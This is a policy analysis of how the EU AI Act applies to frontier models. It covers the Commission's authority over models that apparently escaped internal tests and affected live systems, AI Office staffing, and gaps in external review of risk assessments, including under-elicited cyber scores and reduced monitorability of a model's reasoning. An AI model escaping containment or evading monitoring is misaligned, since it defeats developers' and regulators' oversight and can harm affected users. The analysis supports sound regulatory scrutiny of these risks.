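One of the Commission's two arguments for its authority is that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. The Act offers some support for this, because providers must assess systemic risks that arise from a model's development and may have to notify the Commission before training ends. These duties would achieve little if none applied until release.

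But a duty to consider the risks of development doesn't necessarily remove the exemption for development. A provider could argue that it has to assess those risks by the time it releases the model, and that a model it abandons never comes under the Act. The Commission would have to explain why the lifecycle duties override an exemption that expressly mentions testing.

An unnamed Commission official made a narrower argument to Euronews, saying "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny reported that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

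This argument limits the Commission's role to cases that have caused effects in the EU, and would exclude ordinary research. Its weakness is that the exemption depends on whether a company has released the model, not on what the model does to others, and an accidental break-in is hard to describe as supplying a product. The argument could also make the Act apply only after harm had happened, although the systemic-risk duties are meant to prevent it.

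Another possible argument is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reached live systems did, in a sense, take place in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape.

The companies' position would be weaker if any of the models involved was already on sale. The Next Web described one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship, but Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. The Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

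The Commission may not need to settle the status of the test models, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU and have signed the Code. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested checking whether the companies had kept their commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. If an escape revealed a weakness that a released model shared, the Commission could ask why the company had not changed its assessment of that model.

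That route probably gives the Commission its strongest basis for asking questions. A fine would be harder to justify, because the Commission would have to connect the failure to a duty that already applied. Stanciuc reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To impose a fine on that theory, the Commission would have to address the exemption directly.

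The Commission would also need a remedy that prevented further incidents. Pandit warned that a provider could say it had shut down one model and was now using another. Pandit mentioned restricting internet access during tests as a possible measure, and such a restriction could apply to both models. The Commission might secure it more easily as a voluntary commitment than as a formal measure against a model that nobody outside the company uses.

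Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are sufficient. "The AI Act covers the whole life cycle of these models," she said on 9 October, as quoted in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In the same interview, she rejected complaints from some technology companies that the rules were already outdated, arguing that lawmakers had allowed for new developments by requiring risk assessment, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring.

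These requirements are broad enough to cover a model that escapes from its developer, but the lawyers' objection is about when they begin to apply. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the Commission has the legal powers, but told Soares that the power to restrict or recall applies to dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

Even a victory for the Commission would not settle who pays for the damage. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Benifei. Gori noted that another EU law, the Product Liability Directive, lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori thought that for an AI agent, it might make more sense to examine what the company had done to prevent the escape.

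### Staff, advisers and channels for information

Two units of the AI Office do most of the work relevant to these inquiries. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other examines how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units have 71 staff in total. The Commission expects about 40 more positions to open in them during 2027.

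At the end of July, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Fortune (2026) that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures probably cover mostly the same posts. If so, the extra staff would arrive too late to help with most of the work on the first replies.

The August requests alone went to more than 30 companies. Even if all 71 people had worked only on those requests, there would have been about two for each company. The new posts would raise the total to about 111, but they are contract positions, not the permanent posts that the preamble to the Digital Omnibus calls for. Experts on fixed contracts might leave just as they have learned how a company works.

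Testing a model would take much more time than reading answers about it. At the Code's norm of 20 business days per evaluation, an AI Office team would need 80 business days, or about four months, to test one model for each of the four specified risks in turn. Four teams working at the same time could finish in about one month, but each would need specialists in a different risk.

In an interview reported in InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026), Virkkunen said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that testing them properly required highly qualified people, experience and enough time. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. The adviser can help choose sound methods, but the AI Office still needs people to run the tests.

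It has also opened several channels for others to send it information. According to Mätzler, these include a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. Employees of AI companies can use the whistleblower tool to report violations confidentially.

The whistleblower tool may be most useful for incidents that happen during tests. Customers can report a problem with a model they use, but they rarely learn about an escape from an internal test. An employee might know that a breach took place, or that a company left one out of its answer to the AI Office. With such a tip, the Office's small staff could ask a precise follow-up question instead of searching every company's records for the same evidence.

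### Criticism of slow and thinly staffed enforcement

In September Benifei urged the Commission to give the AI Office the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 6 October that the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The critics included an ally of its president, Ursula von der Leyen.

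Pressure grew in November with an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote the letter, joined by the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper and by researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that systemic risk had changed dramatically in 2026, because new models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems had attacked European computer systems.

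According to Uuk's summary, the letter's signatories call for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to back the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed, and they argue that their measures would benefit European companies.

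Their request for more capacity to verify providers' claims addresses the weakest part of the current arrangements. The most demanding duties depend on what providers report, including how much computation they used and how their models performed in tests. With access to a model, the AI Office could repeat an evaluation and compare the results. The amount of computation would be harder to confirm, because the evidence is likely to be in the records of the provider or its cloud supplier.

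The criticism of the pace is only partly fair. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began. However, it could have started investigating systemic risk without waiting for the answers, at least for models already on the market. Its limited staff and the dispute over unreleased models may explain why it asked questions first.

The Commission had answered similar criticism before the letter appeared. A spokesperson said in September that it already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, and Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. These replies concern the Commission's legal powers more than its capacity to use them. Its most concrete response on staffing is the recruitment planned for 2027.

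## Who checks which part of a risk assessment

A provider's claim that a model's risk is acceptable has five parts: the test score, the elicitation used to obtain it, the inference from the score to real harm, the threshold and the acceptance decision. Outside checks cover them unevenly. In the table, "must" marks a duty and "may" marks an optional action.

| Link | External evaluator | Scientific panel | AI Office | Appointed expert |
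|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Must run tests, using the access the signatory gives | May check, mostly from public models and research | May check, from the Model Report, samples or its own tests | May check if the Commission asks, using the Commission's access |
| Elicitation | Must elicit the model's full ability in its tests | May question it, as far as the methods are public | May check, from records of prompts and tools or its own tests | May check if asked, with access as deep as the parameters |
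| Inference to harm | May comment, from its results and expertise | May challenge it, from research, hearings and incidents | May review it, from the justification in the Model Report | May review it if asked, from tests and documents |
| Threshold | May comment but cannot change it | May advise on it, from the published summary | May question it, from the full Framework | May advise the Commission on it if asked |
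| Acceptance decision | Cannot make or block it | Cannot make or block it, but may issue an alert | May challenge it and request safeguards, restriction or recall | Cannot make or block it, but reports to the Commission |

Only two of the 20 cells contain a duty, and it falls on the signatory, which must arrange the tests. A provider that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have this duty, and signatories can use the exemptions for similar models and for failed searches for an evaluator. The evaluator doesn't have to repeat the provider's own test, so it may use different tasks and never learn whether the provider's score was right.

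External evaluators play a small part in inferring harm, because their tests must have external validity. But they don't have to examine the rest of the inference, such as how many attackers would use the model or how well their targets could defend themselves.

### When an evaluator gets a higher score

Suppose a company's new model solves 30 of 100 cyber tasks. The company's Framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 50% of them. The company concludes that the model is below this threshold and that the risk is acceptable.

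Before release, an external evaluator spends four weeks on the same tasks. It gives the model better tools and lets it take notes and retry failed attacks, and the model then solves 55 of them. The company's claim fails because its own testers did not get the model to show its full ability.

The difference between 30% and 55% is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the tasks are a random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points for the lower score and 10 points for the higher one. It is less certain that the model is above the threshold, because its true success rate could be from about 45% to 65%. That doubt counts against the company, which must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests.

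The sensible response would be to install the stronger safeguards and assess the model again. The company might instead argue that real attackers could not match the evaluator's methods, but this would be weak because the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation as well as elicitation that matches likely attackers. The company could also raise its threshold to 60%. The evaluator could not prevent this, but the company would have to explain the change to the AI Office and include the 55% result in the Model Report.

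How a company counts answers can have a similar effect. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, treating the model as able to do whatever it declined to do. If the invented model had solved 30 tasks, refused 25 and failed 45, this method would have raised its score from 30% to 55% without any new tests. The choice is cautious and OpenAI partly disclosed it, but Lena notes that the system card does not distinguish it from a purely technical decision. The Code has no rule for counting refusals.

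### When everyone gets the same score

Suppose neither the external evaluator, before release, nor the AI Office, afterwards, can get the model above 30%. The score and the elicitation are sound, but the tasks don't represent real attacks. Each one is a puzzle with a single planted flaw in an isolated program. A real attacker might exploit known weaknesses in poorly maintained systems, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next over several days. A model that fails most of the puzzles might still be good at this, and could attack thousands of targets at once.

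Repeating the puzzles could even do harm, because three matching scores look like strong confirmation despite sharing the same flaw. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that poorly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. The company in this example could truthfully say that an independent evaluator and the regulator had both confirmed its result.

Several parties could object to the tasks, at different times and with different effects.

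| Who | When | How | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluator | Before release | Criticise the tasks or add more realistic ones | The signatory must report relevant results but may still proceed |
| Scientific panel | At any time, with more evidence after release | Advise on test methods or issue an alert | Advice may lead signatories to reassess; the AI Office must decide whether to act on an alert |
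| AI Office | Mainly once it has the Model Report | Ask questions or run realistic tests | It can request safeguards if its tests raise serious concern, or pursue a fine for a breach |
| Appointed expert | Once the Commission orders an evaluation | Run realistic tests | The results give the Commission evidence for measures |
| Business that builds on the model | After release | Complain to the AI Office | The AI Office may investigate |

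The external evaluator has the best chance of changing the assessment before the model goes on sale. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes issued its first best-practice guidance for such evaluators, NAAIMES (2026). The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's objectives, choose suitable benchmarks and improve elicitation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But it does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations. An evaluator might therefore recognise that the puzzles are unsuitable but get little help from the guidance in designing better tasks. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers practices, drawn from fields such as psychology and economics, that may improve external validity.

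According to UK AISI, France's AI evaluation institute recommends first working out which decision an evaluation will inform and what results would change the next step. In this example, an evaluator who did this would see that the company plans to proceed after any score safely below 50%, and would have good reason to ask whether a score on these tasks should carry so much weight.

The panel's general advice could have wider effects than an alert. The European Commission lists advice on evaluation methods among the panel's core responsibilities. Suppose the panel published advice that isolated puzzles are a poor guide to real attacks. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report and redo the affected parts of its risk assessment if new developments undermine the external validity of its tests enough to weaken its case for accepting the risk. Several companies might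 therefore have to replace their tests, although each would first judge whether the advice applied to it.

An alert would be harder to justify, because the panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk. Poor tests only leave the risk unknown, so the panel would need further evidence, such as reports that criminals were using the model against real companies.

Businesses that build products on the model would have the most trouble spotting the flaw, because the public summary doesn't have to describe the test tasks. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the European Commission must let the business give its views before closing the case, under the Commission's 2026 regulation.

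In the first example, the 55% result triggers a consequence that the company wrote into its own Framework, but criticism of the tasks has no effect unless it persuades the company or the AI Office.

### Before and after release

Only the external evaluator's check is set to take place before release. The evaluator might still finish long before the company completes its final argument for accepting the risk, because the Code doesn't require the company to show the evaluator that argument.

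The AI Office receives the Framework before release and could question the 50% threshold then. It might have little time, because the Code's deadlines allow a first Framework to arrive as late as a week before release. It may not see the reasons for accepting this model's risk until the day of release.

The panel can give advice at any time, but it usually has little evidence about a model before release. An appointed expert would normally start after release, partly because it is unclear whether the AI Office has the power to test unreleased models. An independent challenge to the company's inference or its decision to accept the risk will therefore probably come when people are already using the model.

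### Three standards of independence

External evaluators, panel members and appointed experts all have to be independent, but under different rules.

| | External evaluator | Panel member | Appointed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The signatory | The Commission, after an open call | The Commission, through a call or procurement, or directly from the panel |
| Independent of whom | The signatory, its subsidiaries and associates | Every provider of AI systems or GPAI models | Every provider of AI systems or GPAI models |
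| Work for a provider | Allowed if it does not create dependence | No job or contract during the term that could affect independence | The Commission considers contracts from at least the previous 12 months |
| Past ties | No fixed period | The declaration form covers five years | Contracts as above, and a declaration of interest |
| Disclosure | Suitable conflict-of-interest policies | Published declaration | Declaration to the Commission |

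The rules on financial ties are loosest for testing under the Code, which is the check most likely to happen. Suppose an evaluation organisation earns a tenth of its income from the company in the cyber example and another tenth from a rival. It could probably still test the company's model under the Code, because neither contract clearly makes it dependent on the company. Before appointing the organisation to test the same model, the Commission would have to consider both contracts. An individual with such contracts would probably have to give them up before joining the panel.

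Some difference in standards makes sense, because a panel member advises on the whole industry for two years, while an external evaluator may test only one model. But a looser standard for the evaluator is harder to justify, because both may do the same work on the same model. The AI Office's planned scoring system may not remove this difference, since it covers only the evaluators that providers engage.

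### One person in several roles

One person can also take part in more than one check. Suppose a panel member votes in March for an alert about the company's cyber model. The AI Office decides to act, and the member becomes one of the three experts who advise the Commission on what to do. In April the Commission appoints the same member to test the model. The member would be testing for a risk they had already voted to flag, and could then advise on measures based on their own results.

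As a safeguard, Article 7(4) of the European Commission's 2025 regulation removes a member from any current panel task in which the appointment could affect their impartiality. In this example, the member would probably have to stop advising on the measures.

The safeguard wouldn't stop the member from testing the model, because it protects the panel's task, not the evaluation. It also covers only current tasks, so the vote in March wouldn't be covered. If the member had helped prepare the alert on the panel's own initiative, it is unclear whether that work would count as an assigned task.

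The company could object to the appointment, but it would have to meet the high standard of proof for removing an expert.

The Commission could avoid most of the problem without losing much expertise by excluding only the panel members who led the work on an alert or now advise on the measures. That would probably rule out just a few people, whereas excluding everyone who voted for the alert would rule out at least 31 of the panel's 60 members.

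An external evaluator could face a similar conflict. An organisation that tested the cyber model for the company in January could apply to test it for the Commission in June. It might be reluctant to find that it had missed something the first time. The Commission could still appoint it, perhaps because few others had the necessary skills.

### The part nobody has to review

No outside party is required to review the validity argument, the reasoning that leads from a test result to a claim about risk. The signatory must write a detailed justification and keep it up to date. The AI Office receives it but doesn't have to approve it, reply to it or read it by a particular date.

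The Code's rules on risk assurance come closest to imposing a duty. According to the European Commission's text, a signatory must give its board or another independent body internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance that its risk processes are adequate. Third-party auditors could provide the external part. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a signatory can't treat external assurance as purely optional. If none of its own auditors understood cyberattacks, for example, there would be a good argument that it needed an outside one. But the assurance covers only the company's processes, and a company with a sound procedure for choosing test tasks might still choose bad ones.

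The Act suggests that the Commission should assess evidence of compliance from providers that do not adhere to the Code. But it sets no deadline and does not specify that the assessment must cover the validity argument.

The list of risks has a similar gap, because outside evaluators test for the systemic risks that the signatory has identified and may never examine one that it decided was not systemic. Less is also known about what companies do with worrying results. GovAI found limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings on biological risk before and after release.

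Parts of the argument in a risk assessment depend on values, so more evaluators would not settle every disagreement. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. An evaluator could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but not whether releasing the model justified that loss.

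Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the steps at which providers make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would state which position they took at each step and why. The AI Office could then compare companies and question those that repeatedly differed from the rest. In the cyber example, the company would have to present its choice of puzzles as a decision, which would make that choice easier to challenge. Someone would still have to read the explanation and know enough about cyberattacks to see the problem.

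### For and against leaving the judgement with providers

There are good reasons to let the provider make the argument and the regulator review it selectively. The provider knows how it trained the model, which tests failed and how customers use its products. An outsider might need months to learn as much, and by then the provider could have released a successor.

Outsiders also have no settled standard for approving the argument. Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that safety benchmarks were still in development, and proposed combining them with capability triggers so that a model's score on capability tests would not be the only signal of risk. A mandatory review based on today's benchmarks might turn weak tests into official requirements. Martino Lena doubts that regulators should set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so quickly.

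Selective review also keeps responsibility with the provider. If an official had to approve each model, a provider could later defend itself by pointing to the approval. Under the current rules, the AI Office can focus on the most worrying models, and providers can't be sure which claims the office will check. Providers must also keep their test documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, so officials can examine old claims if new evidence appears.

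But selective review works only if the AI Office can tell what to review, and providers supply much of its information. A signatory identifies the risks, sets the thresholds, decides whether a new model is similar to an old one and judges whether new research undermines its tests. It must also report its own incidents, which OpenAI failed to do in the RubyGems case. In the puzzle example, the Model Report would contain an accurate score confirmed by an independent evaluator, and nothing in that result would alert a busy official.

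The people who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter warned of this problem in their July 2025 statement on the chapter. They said nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments in frontier AI and working out what they meant for the Office's work. They called for a technical foresight unit and supported a proposal for 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone. More than a year later, the AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 staff between them.

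Relying on self-declaration is hardest to justify when a company infers potential harm from a model's test score. Outside evaluators already provide a second opinion on what a model can do, and companies and governments may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. Whether a set of tasks represents real attacks is more a question for experts, and an evaluator who has just spent a month on those tasks is well placed to answer it. The Code could require external evaluators to comment on this without giving them a veto or waiting for an agreed standard.

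### The comparison with online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, does require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year (Article 37). The audit covers their legal duties, including the duty to assess systemic risks. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor also makes recommendations, and the platform has one month to explain how it will follow them or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report but may redact parts of it.

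If similar rules applied to the company in the cyber example, an auditor would have to judge whether its risk assessment complied with the law, and could naturally ask then whether the puzzles represented real attacks. The DSA's independence rules are also more specific than the Code's. An auditor can't provide the platform with related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

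The DSA approach would still leave problems, because the platform chooses and pays its auditor. A yearly audit is also better suited to a service that runs continuously than to a company that releases several models a year. By the time an auditor reported on the cyber model, the company might have replaced it.

Soder and Oueslati cited these audits to argue for outside assessment of AI models, but they offered no evidence that the audits had improved the platforms' risk assessments. The platforms had published their first audit reports only about four months earlier. The DSA therefore supports their case mainly as a legal precedent.
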